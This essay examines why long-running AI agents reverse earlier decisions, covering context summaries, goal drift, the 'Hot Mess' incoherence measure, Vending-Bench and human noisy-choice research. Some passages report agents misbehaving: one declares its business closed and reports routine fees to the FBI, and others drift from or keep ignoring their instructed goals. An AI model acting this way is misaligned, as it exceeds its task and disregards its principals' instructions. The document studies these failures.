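Deleting a mistake from an agent's context doesn't undo it, though a harness might try this if visible errors encourage more errors. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested such deletion with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. One of the two models took over the task from each of 319 saved states in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan.

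In one version, the researchers added a note that identified the error and gave the correct value. The new agent then got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note. In another version, they rewrote the history to show the earlier agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong value in the grid. This reduced the share of correct entries from 50% to 44%.

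The note and the rewritten history both gave the agent the correct value, but the rewritten history did not help, which suggests that agents do more than copy what they see. The agent may have treated the rewritten entry as finished. The note and the rewritten action also differed in their position and apparent author, so truthfulness may not explain the whole gap. 80% of runs with the rewritten history used all the available steps, compared with 60% of runs with the note, and some of these runs might have recovered with more steps.

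Suppose our agent starts moving the project to B by mistake, notices the error, and then compacts its context. If the summary contains only "database: A", the agent has no reason to look for files that still use B. "Database: A, but three files still import B" would be more useful, even though it keeps a record of the mistake.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and warns that clearing the context also removes the diagnosis of the failure. Pakhomov and colleagues cite an experiment on models with at most 1.7 billion parameters in which deleting the failed step produced the most repeats, because without a record of the failure the model had no reason to avoid the same call.

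A fresh start can still be better when the old attempt contains little useful information. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small coding models either wrote a new program without seeing their failed one or reflected on the failure first. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, starting fresh did 6.1 percentage points better. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods did equally well, but reflection produced 2.5 times as much output.

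Past mistakes may also teach an agent how to recover. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that had recovered from one error and later made another. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors when the type was the same and 47.5% when it was different. But some types of error may be easier to fix, which would raise the same-type rate even if agents learned nothing.

### When forgetting helps

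Forgetting a choice leads an agent to reverse good and bad decisions alike. Whether forgetting does more harm than good depends on how often the first choice was right and how often the agent would be right if it chose again.

Suppose an agent must choose between two options, one of which is right. An agent with a record of its first choice always keeps that choice, while an agent without one chooses again, and its new choice is right 70% of the time. For now, assume the new choice is independent of the first.

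| | First choice right 90% of the time | First choice right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice reversed | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% | 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% |
| Wrong choice reversed | 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% | 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% |
| Right at the end, with the record | 90% | 50% |
| Right at the end, after forgetting | 70% | 70% |

Forgetting lowers the first agent's accuracy by 20 percentage points and raises the second agent's by 20 points. If the first choice were also right 70% of the time, forgetting would not change accuracy, but the agent would switch in 42% of cases.

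In practice, the two choices are unlikely to be independent, because the same model makes both. Gemma 3 12B answered about 76% of the latitude questions correctly. Two independent answers with that accuracy would differ about 36% of the time, but the model changed only about 12% of its answers when its first answer was hidden and the advice was blank, so it must have repeated many of its errors. This correlation changes the number of reversals but not the net effect on accuracy, which is always the fresh choice's accuracy minus the first choice's.

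The number of reversals still matters if each migration again takes 40 steps. Suppose the right library saves 100 steps over the rest of the project. If the first choice is right half the time, forgetting saves an average of 0.2 × 100 = 20 steps through better decisions. But if the choices are independent, the agent switches half the time, and migrations take an average of 0.5 × 40 = 20 steps, which cancels the gain. If the agent switched only to correct mistakes, it would switch 20% of the time and save an average of 12 steps overall. If the first choice is right 90% of the time, forgetting adds an average of 20 steps through worse decisions and, assuming independence, another 13.6 through migrations.

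An agent's first choice is most likely to be worse than a fresh one if the agent made it early, before reading the code or learning what the user needed. The first choice is likely to be better if it was based on a test result the agent can no longer see, as with the load test. In that case, the fresh choice could be right much less than 70% of the time.

An agent could match the better column entry in each case without forgetting anything, by reconsidering the decision with the record in view and following the more reliable choice when the two disagree. With the figures above, when the first choice is 90% accurate, it is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. When it is 50% accurate, the fresh choice is right in 35 of every 50. To judge which choice is more reliable, the agent needs to know how it made the first one. A record of "library A, a guess before reading the code" gives it a good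 reason to choose again, while "library A, after a load test" does not.

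## How much of the inconsistency in long runs comes from memory

Suppose ten agents each build the inventory service. Six finish with library A and four with library B, and two of the ten switch libraries along the way. Lost memory could account for all of this variation or none of it, because other causes produce the same pattern.

| Cause | In the library project | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
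| Sampling noise | The model gives B a 10% chance and happens to draw it | Repeat the call with the same context |
| Numerical differences in serving | Rounding tips a near-tie from A to B | Repeat the call at temperature zero on a busy server and on an idle one |
| Sensitivity to wording | "B is fast" and "B has high throughput" lead to different choices | Rephrase the context but keep its facts |
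| Compounding errors | The agent breaks its installation of A, then concludes that A doesn't work | Restart from a state before the mistake |
| Conflicting goals from training | The model has learned both to be careful and to please users, and this user sounds impatient | Vary the user's tone but keep the history |

Numerical differences are probably the least familiar of these. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model server usually processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times, even at temperature zero.

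The difference matters only when two tokens are almost tied. But a long chain of reasoning contains thousands of tokens, so a near-tie is likely somewhere, and one different token can change the reasoning that follows. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency between runs at temperature zero.

### Splitting the variation

Take one history, just before a compaction. Let C be 1 if the agent picks B at the next decision and 0 if it picks A, and let S be the summary it works from. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, splits the variation in the choice into two parts:

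Var(C) = E[Var(C|S)] + Var(E[C|S]).

E[Var(C|S)] is the average variation among repeated choices from the same summary, including variation from sampling noise and numerical differences. Var(E[C|S]) is the variation between summaries in how often the agent picks B.

For example, suppose eight out of ten summaries keep the load test, and the agent then picks B 10% of the time. The other two omit it, and the agent picks B 90% of the time. A choice with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both kinds of summary, so E[Var(C|S)] = 0.09. Overall, the agent picks B in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of cases, so the total variance is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924. The remaining 0.1024, or 53% of the total, comes from differences between summaries.

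The variance can't reveal an error that every summary makes. If all ten lost the load test, the agent would pick B 90% of the time whichever summary it had. The total variance would fall to 0.09, so the agent would look more consistent even though its memory was worse. To detect this, we also need the systematic shift,

E[C|summary] − E[C|full history].

If the agent picks B 5% of the time with the full history, the shift is 0.21 when two summaries leave out the test and 0.85 when all of them do.

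An experimenter could estimate all three quantities by generating several summaries of the same history and sampling m choices from each. If p̂ is the share of B for one summary, then p̂(1 − p̂) × m/(m − 1) estimates the variance for that summary, and the average over summaries estimates E[Var(C|S)]. The variance of p̂ across summaries overstates Var(E[C|S]), because even identical summaries would give slightly different shares by chance. To correct for this, the experimenter subtracts the estimate of E[Var(C|S)] divided by m, which is about 0.009 in the example with ten choices per summary. Estimating the shift only requires sampling more choices, made with the full history.

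These terms don't separate the effects of memory from other causes of inconsistency. Two summaries may contain the same facts in different words, so Var(E[C|S]) includes sensitivity to wording unless the experimenter also tests paraphrases. The variation within one summary can also come partly from memory loss, since an agent with less evidence may be less sure. In the example, this variation is 0.09, compared with 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 when the agent has the full history.

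Whole runs also differ in their history before the compaction, H, which adds a third term, Var(E[C|H]). This term includes the effects of early mistakes that send a run in a different direction and of any earlier compaction. We therefore can't tell from the spread in final results how much memory contributed.

### Errors that vary from run to run

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of AI models in a related way, but measures them against the right answer. Bias is the error of a model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average, so the error is bias² + variance. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its errors show no consistent pattern.

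On coding tasks, the researchers recorded which of a task's automated tests each run passed. If a share p of runs passes a test, the error for that test is 1 − p, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the total variance across tests divided by the total error. If a task has two tests and every run passes the same one, the variance and error-incoherence are both zero. If each test passes in half of the runs, runs still pass one test on average, but the error-incoherence is (0.25 + 0.25)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

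Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the input as well as sampling noise.

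Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and, on coding tasks, with the number of actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer answers were more incoherent, although they were right about as often as the shorter ones. The same was true of coding runs with more actions.

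None of these experiments varied the agent's memory, for example by removing or restoring part of its history. The coding agents worked in a simple loop of up to 250 messages. Inconsistency also rose on multiple-choice questions, where there was no earlier work to forget. Memory might still have contributed to the coding results if the agents made poor use of early messages, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

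Length may not be the cause either. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer choices than a short one, in which case the inconsistency would reflect the questions more than the models. An agent may also take more steps because it is lost. The hot mess paper itself gives some reason for caution, since error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget.

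Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance of o4-mini's answers in proportion to the number averaged, as theory predicts. A coding agent could similarly sample a decision several times before acting on it. This would help against sampling noise but not against a bad summary. If the agent picks B 90% of the time because the summary omits the load test, a majority vote over nine samples will almost always pick B.

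### Disputes over the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that a ratio does not measure how often a model fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" by the paper's definition but would make hardly any errors. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that the measure describes what a model's failures look like, separately from its overall error, and revised the accompanying blog post to make this explicit. He considers RobertM's example a fairly good position, because a model that errs this way is less likely to pursue the same wrong goal each time.

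Another reply on behalf of the paper suggested the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency" and distinguished this from correlation between errors within a single transcript. The distinction matters here because a reversal happens within a single run.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones when the questions were easy. On the hardest questions they were about as incoherent or more so, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. RobertM argues that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein counters that it clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings. But one of these used toy models of at most about 5 million parameters, trained to imitate a simple optimisation procedure, and the other was a survey in which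 a few people ranked animals, institutions, well-known humans and AI models by intelligence and coherence. Neither is strong evidence about large language models, so the mixed Qwen3 result is better evidence.

### The vending machine

An early test of long runs seemed to rule out memory as a cause of inconsistency. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. The agents emailed suppliers, ordered stock and set prices in runs of up to 2,000 messages. Each agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but could store notes in a scratchpad and two databases.

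Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218 over five runs, against $844 for a person who did the task once. Its runs varied widely. In the shortest run, the agent treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, failed to restock the machine and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.

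Failures usually began when the agent had the delivery date but tried to restock in the morning, before the goods had arrived. This looks more like a misunderstanding than a lost record. Notes didn't necessarily help, since Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read it back.

To test whether long input caused the breakdowns, Backlund and Petersson compared the day on which an agent stopped selling with the day on which its 30,000 tokens were full. These are averages for five of the nine models:

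| Model | Sales stopped | Memory full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 102 | Day 51 |
| o3-mini | Day 86 | Day 52 |
| GPT-4o | Day 65 | Day 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 25 | Day 111 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 8 | Day 32 |

The correlation across all nine models was only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson concluded that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits. Their data support the narrower conclusion that growth in the input can't have been the immediate trigger for Sonnet, whose input had stopped growing 51 days before its sales stopped. But once the memory was full, the harness deleted old text every day, and any deletion could have contributed to a later failure. Seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after their memory had filled, so only the early failures of Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro are hard to blame on deleted text.

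They also tested one model, GPT-4o mini, with different amounts of memory, and it did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 30,000 or 10,000. If deletion had been the main problem, more memory should have helped. But each condition had only five runs, with highly variable results, and results from a small 2024 model are weak evidence about current agents.

Vending-Bench 2, a longer successor to the test, lasts a simulated year, and in a version called the Arena, several agents compete, each with its own machine. *AutoVend* (2026) describes newer benchmarks in which agents run online shops or a supermarket. It notes that most are scored by the money the business has made, and that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. If a 2026 model earns more than its predecessors, it may be remembering its decisions better, or it may just understand delivery times. Telling these apart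 would require running the same model with different memory systems and recording when it abandons a decision.

### Drifting away from a goal

Experiments on goal drift come closer to separating forgetting from other causes. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated investment fund with a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of its portfolio. They measured drift by how much less of the budget an agent invested in line with its goal than in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

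In the harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a set period and then return to reducing emissions. The four models, all from 2024, drifted more after a longer profit phase, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

A longer profit phase puts more text between the goal and the decision, but it also fills the context with examples of profit-seeking. To try to separate these effects, Arike and colleagues first replaced the whole phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift fell substantially in nearly every case. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these meaningless replies, which suggests that the agents were imitating their apparent past behaviour.

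This suggests that the drift comes from imitation rather than distance, but Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. A repeated token is also easy to ignore, so 90,000 tokens of real market news might distract an agent from its goal more. An agent that copies random strings also can't buy any stocks, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing profit.

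*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 steps of messages urging them to abandon the goal of profit. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, even though the original goal was still in their instructions. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

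In this case the agent goes wrong because of what is in its context, as with the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured. Deleting the older model's actions might have helped. Similarly, a coding agent that takes over a half-finished migration to B could continue it despite a standing instruction to use A.

Some of what these studies call drift is a failure to change course. After the profit phase, agents were worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. Switching was the right response to the new instruction, and the visible history seems to have made it harder for the agents.

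The newer study doesn't settle the role of length. Models that took over from GPT-4o mini drifted more when the earlier phase had lasted 32 steps rather than 16, but as in the original experiment, the longer phase contained both more text and more examples to imitate. Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room and found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

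### Contradictions with nothing to forget

Models can contradict themselves even when every prompt contains all the relevant information. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each prompt described a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments or hotel rooms. Some prompts asked for the most the person would pay for an item. Others presented two priced offers and asked how much one price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive.

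Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for room X, which costs $250, and up to $380 for room Y, which costs $300. X is then worth $50 more than its price and Y is worth $80 more, so Y should remain the better offer until its price rises by $30. If the model estimates in a direct comparison that Y would have to become $20 cheaper to match X, that comparison favours X and contradicts the separate estimates.

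Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times per model, in separate calls that contained no earlier answers. They then looked for a utility function, a fixed value for each item, that would fit the average answers. They describe a single answer Y to question c as

Y = m(c) + δ(c) + ε.

Here m(c) is the answer implied by the best-fitting utility function, δ(c) is the discrepancy that remains however often the question is repeated, and ε is sampling noise. A consistent model would have δ(c) = 0 for every question.

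None of the six models was consistent. For five of them, the test rejected the hypothesis that a single utility function fit their answers in all nine combinations of item type and preference description. For Qwen 3.6 27B, it did so in four of the nine. The typical discrepancy was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotel rooms. The discrepancy usually changed only the size of a preference, but in 2.1% to 12.5% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question favoured opposite offers by more than sampling noise could explain.

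The test assumes that an item's value in dollars doesn't depend on how much money the person has left. A strict budget could break this assumption without making the person's choices inconsistent. Ford and colleagues also used a small set of artificial items, so the percentages may not carry over to other decisions. Still, memory loss can't explain the contradictions, because the task didn't require remembering anything.

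This complicates the test of restoring an agent's history. Suppose an agent originally compared A and B side by side, but its summary mentions only B, so it now asks whether B is good enough. If it picks B with the summary and A with the full history, the cause may be the load test missing from the summary. But the full history also restores the original comparison, and the change in the question could have been enough to change the answer. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking for the same side-by-side comparison in both conditions.

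### The comparison that is missing

The best evidence that memory loss changes choices comes from experiments that changed only what the agent could see of its past. Using matched contexts, Min and colleagues found that summaries shift an agent's next actions. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, repeating a lost instruction made deletions much less common. But these experiments measure single actions, short continuations or broken instructions, so they don't show what share of the reversed decisions in long projects is caused by memory loss.

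To measure how much of the inconsistency comes from memory, an experimenter would need saved points from long tasks, each taken after the agent had made a decision and recorded its reasons. Copies of the agent would continue from each point with one of three contexts: a summary, the full history, or a short brief with the decision, the evidence for it and the current state of the work. The million-token windows of current models can hold a full history of several hundred thousand tokens. One saved point would need 300 continuations if the experimenter ran ten from each of ten summaries and 100 from each of the other two contexts. Each continuation would have to run long enough for the decision to come up again, and the experimenter would exclude any reversal that new evidence justified.

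Suppose agents reversed the decision in 12% of continuations with a summary, 7% with the full history and 3% with the brief. Replacing the history with a summary would then account for 5 percentage points, and poor use of a long context for about 4. The other 3 would come from causes such as sampling noise and conflicting goals. That 3 might be too low, because a brief also draws attention to the decision, which could make an agent keep it more firmly than good memory alone would. A control brief of the same length about a different decision would separate the effect of a short context from the effect of having the right information in it.

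## Why noise makes human choices inconsistent, and when that pays

People also change their answers when the options stay the same, even with both in front of them. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) showed 21 people the same three pairs of imaginary job candidates, up to 162 times per pair. Bar heights showed each candidate's scores for intelligence, motivation and experience, and participants had to pick the candidate with the higher average. One participant picked the first candidate over the second 65% of the time. Two separate answers from this person would differ about 46% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35), which is also the average across all participants and pairs.

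This is a hard case, because the three candidates had equal averages. When one candidate was better, the same people picked the better one in 85% to 98% of trials. Someone who picks the better candidate 95% of the time would still give two different answers about 10% of the time when asked the same question twice.

Standard economic theory doesn't predict inconsistent choices, because it implies that a person's choice should be perfectly predictable from the returns each option offers, as Woodford (2022) explains in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*. He adds that this implication is hard to test outside the laboratory, where an observer can't be sure how the possible returns looked to the person choosing.

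### Two models of noisy choice

Random-utility models keep the idea of a stable preference and add error. Each option has a fixed value to the person, its utility u, but the person perceives it with a random error that differs each time. They pick whichever option seems better at that moment. In a common version, the probability of picking A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[u(A) − u(B)]/s)),

where s measures the size of the errors. If A and B are equally good, the person picks A half the time. If A is better by s, they pick it 73% of the time, and two answers differ 39% of the time. If A is better by 3s, they pick it 95% of the time, and two answers differ 9% of the time.

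*Noise in Cognition* (2025), a review, distinguishes errors in the estimates people compare from lapses, in which a person gives a response they didn't intend. A lapse can happen however large the gap between the options is, so not all errors become rarer as that gap grows.

Evidence-accumulation models describe how a decision builds up over time. The person considers one attribute or piece of evidence after another and keeps a running total for each option. Leaving out gradual forgetting, which Tsetsos and colleagues include, the total for A after step t is

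Y_A(t) = Y_A(t−1) + I_A(t) + ξz(t).

Here I_A(t) is the value of A that the person takes in at that step, z(t) is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and ξ is the size of the noise in the running total. Tsetsos and colleagues call noise in the running total late noise. Early noise affects I_A(t) itself, as when someone misjudges the height of a bar. Whether an inconsistent rule can help depends on whether the noise is early or late.

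### Cycles and changing rankings

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles are a bigger problem for standard theory than an occasional changed answer, because no utility scale can represent them. According to *Transitivity, contextuality and decision making* (2025), the lack of such a scale was a major reason Tversky gave for requiring preferences to be transitive.

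A single cycle is weak evidence that someone lacks a consistent ranking, though. Suppose a person values A more than B by s, and B more than C by s. The formula above gives a 73% chance of choosing A over B, 73% for B over C and 88% for A over C. If the person answers the three questions separately, the answers form a cycle 13% of the time, even though the underlying ranking is consistent. Someone who answers at random produces a cycle 25% of the time.

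Researchers therefore look at repeated choices. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that someone who picks A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, also picks A over C more than half the time. The random-utility formula satisfies this condition however large the errors are.

In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober disputed the evidence for cycles. They found that most of the reported violations weren't significant under a more suitable statistical test. They also argued that someone whose ranking changes could violate the condition even if the ranking is transitive at every moment. Tsetsos and colleagues give the example of a diner who ranks meat first, then fish, then salad on Mondays, when the meat specialist is cooking. On Wednesdays, when the fish is fresh, the order is fish, salad, meat. On Fridays, when the salad is on offer,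 it is salad, meat, fish. Over the three days, the diner picks meat over fish two-thirds of the time, and does the same for fish over salad and salad over meat.

A stricter test, called the triangle inequality, allows for such changes. It requires

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Whenever a person ranks A above B and B above C, a transitive ranking must also put A above C, so the sum at that moment can't exceed 1. Its average over many moments can't exceed 1 either. The diner's choices are right at this limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

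In the experiment with job candidates, 11 of the 21 participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, but only three significantly violated the triangle inequality. For one of those three, the sum was 0.80 + 0.81 − 0.18 = 1.43, so no mixture of rankings can explain that participant's choices. For the participant who picked the first candidate 65% of the time, the sum was 0.65 + 0.62 − 0.42 = 0.85, so a mixture could explain the choices.

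Tsetsos and colleagues reply that a mixture is implausible here because little changed between trials. The scores appeared in a different order each time, and people gave more weight to the last score, but a simulation of this effect produced hardly any violations. This is a good argument about their task, though it doesn't show that cycles are common elsewhere. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) cites Regenwetter's work for the conclusion that violations are relatively scarce in both humans and animals. *Recasting a biologically motivated computational model* shows that Tsetsos and colleagues' model can itself be written in a random-utility framework.

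The choice of test can change how researchers classify people. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain-imaging study, used an "index of intransitivity". In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticise the index because it isn't based on a model of choice, and reclassify the study's participants with the two tests above. The choice of test also matters for patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, a region involved in valuing options. They produce more cycles than healthy people, but according to *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, their preferences are transitive and only change more often, since every patient's choices fit a mixture of transitive rankings.

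### Giving less weight to the weaker value

Noise alone doesn't favour a particular option. *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes* (2015) points out that errors in perception raise the value of the better option as often as that of the worse one, so they don't cause systematic reversals. A systematic cycle needs a choice rule that produces it, and according to the noise-based rationale, such a rule can be the best way to choose when processing is noisy.

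Tsetsos and colleagues propose a rule called "selective integration". Someone comparing two options looks at one attribute at a time and gives less weight to whichever option is worse on it. For someone choosing between Bali and Berlin, Berlin's reasonable weather counts for less than it should because Bali's is excellent.

Here are three holidays with the scores from their example. A higher score for price means a cheaper holiday.

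| | Weather | Price | Culture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali | 20 | 15 | 10 | 45 |
| Berlin | 15 | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| Boston | 10 | 20 | 15 | 45 |

Suppose the person compares two cities at a time and halves the lower score on each attribute. Bali beats Berlin on weather and price, so it gets 20 + 15 + 5 = 40. Berlin wins only on culture, so it gets 7.5 + 5 + 20 = 32.5. Berlin beats Boston and Boston beats Bali by the same margin, so the choices form a cycle.

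This cycle does no harm because the three holidays are equally good. But the rule can also lead to a worse choice. If Berlin scored one point higher on every attribute, its total would be 48, but its weighted score would be only 8 + 5.5 + 21 = 34.5, against Bali's 40. Someone who could add up the scores without error would do better to weight them equally.

The rule can help when the errors come later. Tsetsos and colleagues simulated a choice between two options whose values average 100 and 95, with early noise that has a standard deviation of 10. The chooser adds up 12 samples of each. Using these settings, we can estimate how often the chooser picks the better option with equal weights and with half weights, both with and without further noise with a standard deviation of 15.

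| Noise | Equal weights | Lower value gets half weight |
|---|---|---|
| Early noise only | 89% | 86% |
| Further noise enters late, in the running totals | 75% | 84% |
| Further noise enters early, before the weighting | 75% | 73% |

Halving the lower value widens the average gap between the two options from 5 to about 17 per sample. Late noise is added after this step and stays the same size, so it is less likely to hide the larger gap. But in about 36% of samples the worse option looks better, and the rule then exaggerates a misleading difference. This is why half weights do worse when there is no late noise. If the further noise enters before the weighting, the worse option looks better in about 42% of samples, and the rule magnifies these errors too.

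The result therefore requires noise that enters after the person has down-weighted the weaker value. In the simulations by Tsetsos and colleagues, the best amount of down-weighting increased with this late noise and decreased with early noise.

### Do people use the rule because it pays?

In another of their experiments, 28 people watched two streams of nine bars and picked the stream with the higher average. When the averages were equal but one stream won six of the nine comparisons, they picked that stream 61% to 63% of the time. Slowing the bars to one pair a second didn't remove this preference, and in another experiment it was stronger with 12 pairs than with six. So neither haste nor too little information seems to explain it.

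Counting wins would also produce this preference and the holiday cycle, but it doesn't explain why people were more accurate when the better stream had more variable bars. If one option scores 20 and 10 and another scores 15 and 15, each wins once, so counting gives a tie. Selective integration that halves the lower score in each pair gives the first option 20 + 5 = 25 and the second 7.5 + 15 = 22.5, so it favors the more variable option.

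In models fitted to the choices, estimated late noise was much larger than early noise. People with more late noise gave less weight to the weaker values, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.81 across four experiments. Simulated data showed no such correlation, so the fitting method didn't create it. A later study, *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* (2022), found a similar relationship, with a correlation above 0.43.

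A correlation across people doesn't show that they adjust the rule to their own noise. Inattentive people might both make noisier decisions and overlook weaker values. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (2019) attributes some poor decisions to people's failure to recognise their own noise, which would make it hard for them to compensate deliberately. Evolution or practice could still have shaped the rule without people being aware of their noise.

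If the person simply tripled both values before adding them up, they would do better than with selective integration. The average gap would be 15, and equal weights would pick the better option 86% of the time despite the late noise. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but assume that people can't amplify everything, because the brain has limited energy and computing capacity. In *Do humans make good decisions?*, Summerfield and Tsetsos (2014) discuss the related view that inconsistent choices come from efficient coding, which gives expected inputs more gain than others. The case that selective integration is optimal therefore depends on a limit to amplification as well as on late noise.

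The scale of the values matters too. Halving 95 opens a large gap because 95 is large. With averages of 10 and 5 and the same noise, half weights would leave the average gap at about 5 and slightly reduce accuracy. Bar heights have a natural zero, but the zero point is less obvious for the weather or the quality of a holiday.

### Learning from an option that nobody picks

A third option can reverse a choice even if nobody would pick it. Suppose someone chooses between a gamble with an 83% chance of winning $12 and one with a 67% chance of winning $15. Their expected values are almost the same, $9.96 and $10.05. Adding a 78% chance of $10, which has worse odds and a smaller prize than the first gamble, tends to move people towards the first. Adding a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both respects, tends to move them towards the second. Psychologists call this the attraction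 effect and the added option a decoy.

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, describe an experiment by Douglas Wedell with these gambles. About 20% of the time, people switched gambles when the decoy changed, each time picking the one that beat the decoy. Inconsistent guessing could also produce this pattern, so Wedell compared it with the opposite one, in which people picked the gamble that didn't beat the decoy each time. The opposite pattern was rarer. This difference disappeared when the decoy had a lower prize than both gambles and favoured neither, so adding a third option wasn't enough to cause it.

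Selective integration can also produce this kind of reversal, but Howes and colleagues explain it differently. They assume that people can judge gambles in two imperfect ways. People can multiply each gamble's probability by its prize, with some error, and they can compare one gamble's probability and prize with another's to see which is larger. The comparisons provide information that the noisy calculation may have missed.

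A simplified version shows why. Suppose A, B and D each have an unknown value drawn from the same distribution. A and B are then equally likely to be better. Now suppose the person learns that B is better than D. Of the six possible orders, this leaves three:

- B, A, D
- B, D, A
- A, B, D

B beats A in two of the three, so the probability that B is better than A rises from 1/2 to 2/3. D therefore gives the person information about B, even though D is not worth choosing.

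Suppose the person's own calculation favours A, and such calculations are right 60% of the time. The calculation alone gives odds of 3 to 2 for A, and the comparison with D alone gives odds of 2 to 1 for B. If the two are independent, the combined odds for B are 2 × 2/3 = 4/3, or a probability of about 57%. The person should therefore pick B, though without D they should pick A. If the calculations were right 80% of the time, the combined odds for B would be 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, and the person should stay with A.

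Howes and colleagues' full model estimates each gamble's expected value from both kinds of information and chooses the gamble with the highest estimate. Without noise in the calculation, the model never reversed its choices. As the noise increased, the model reversed more often but also earned more than a version that used only the calculation. After the researchers adjusted its two noise levels and its weighting of probabilities, the model matched Wedell's results with an average error of 1.2 percentage points.

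In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) found that the attraction effect persisted when the gambles differed in expected value, so that the choice had consequences, but disappeared when the difference was large. This gives the model some support, because a noisy calculation can usually detect a large difference, so the comparison with a decoy adds little.

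Decoys that people can see but not choose are a harder test. If someone learns that D is better than B, the same reasoning lowers the probability that B beats A to 1/3. An unavailable but superior option should therefore make people less likely to choose the option it beats. One study of gambles found this, but in six of ten conditions across two experiments on consumer goods, such decoys made people more likely to choose the option the decoy beat. Howes and colleagues discuss this conflict but don't resolve it.

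The probability of 2/3 also assumes that the third option, D, came from the same distribution as A and B. An experimenter who wants a decoy for B makes D worse than B, whatever B is worth, so the fact that B beats D is no evidence that B beats A. People in the experiments may have been applying a rule that works in ordinary life, or making a mistake. The same doubt applies outside the laboratory, because shops also choose which products to put next to each other.

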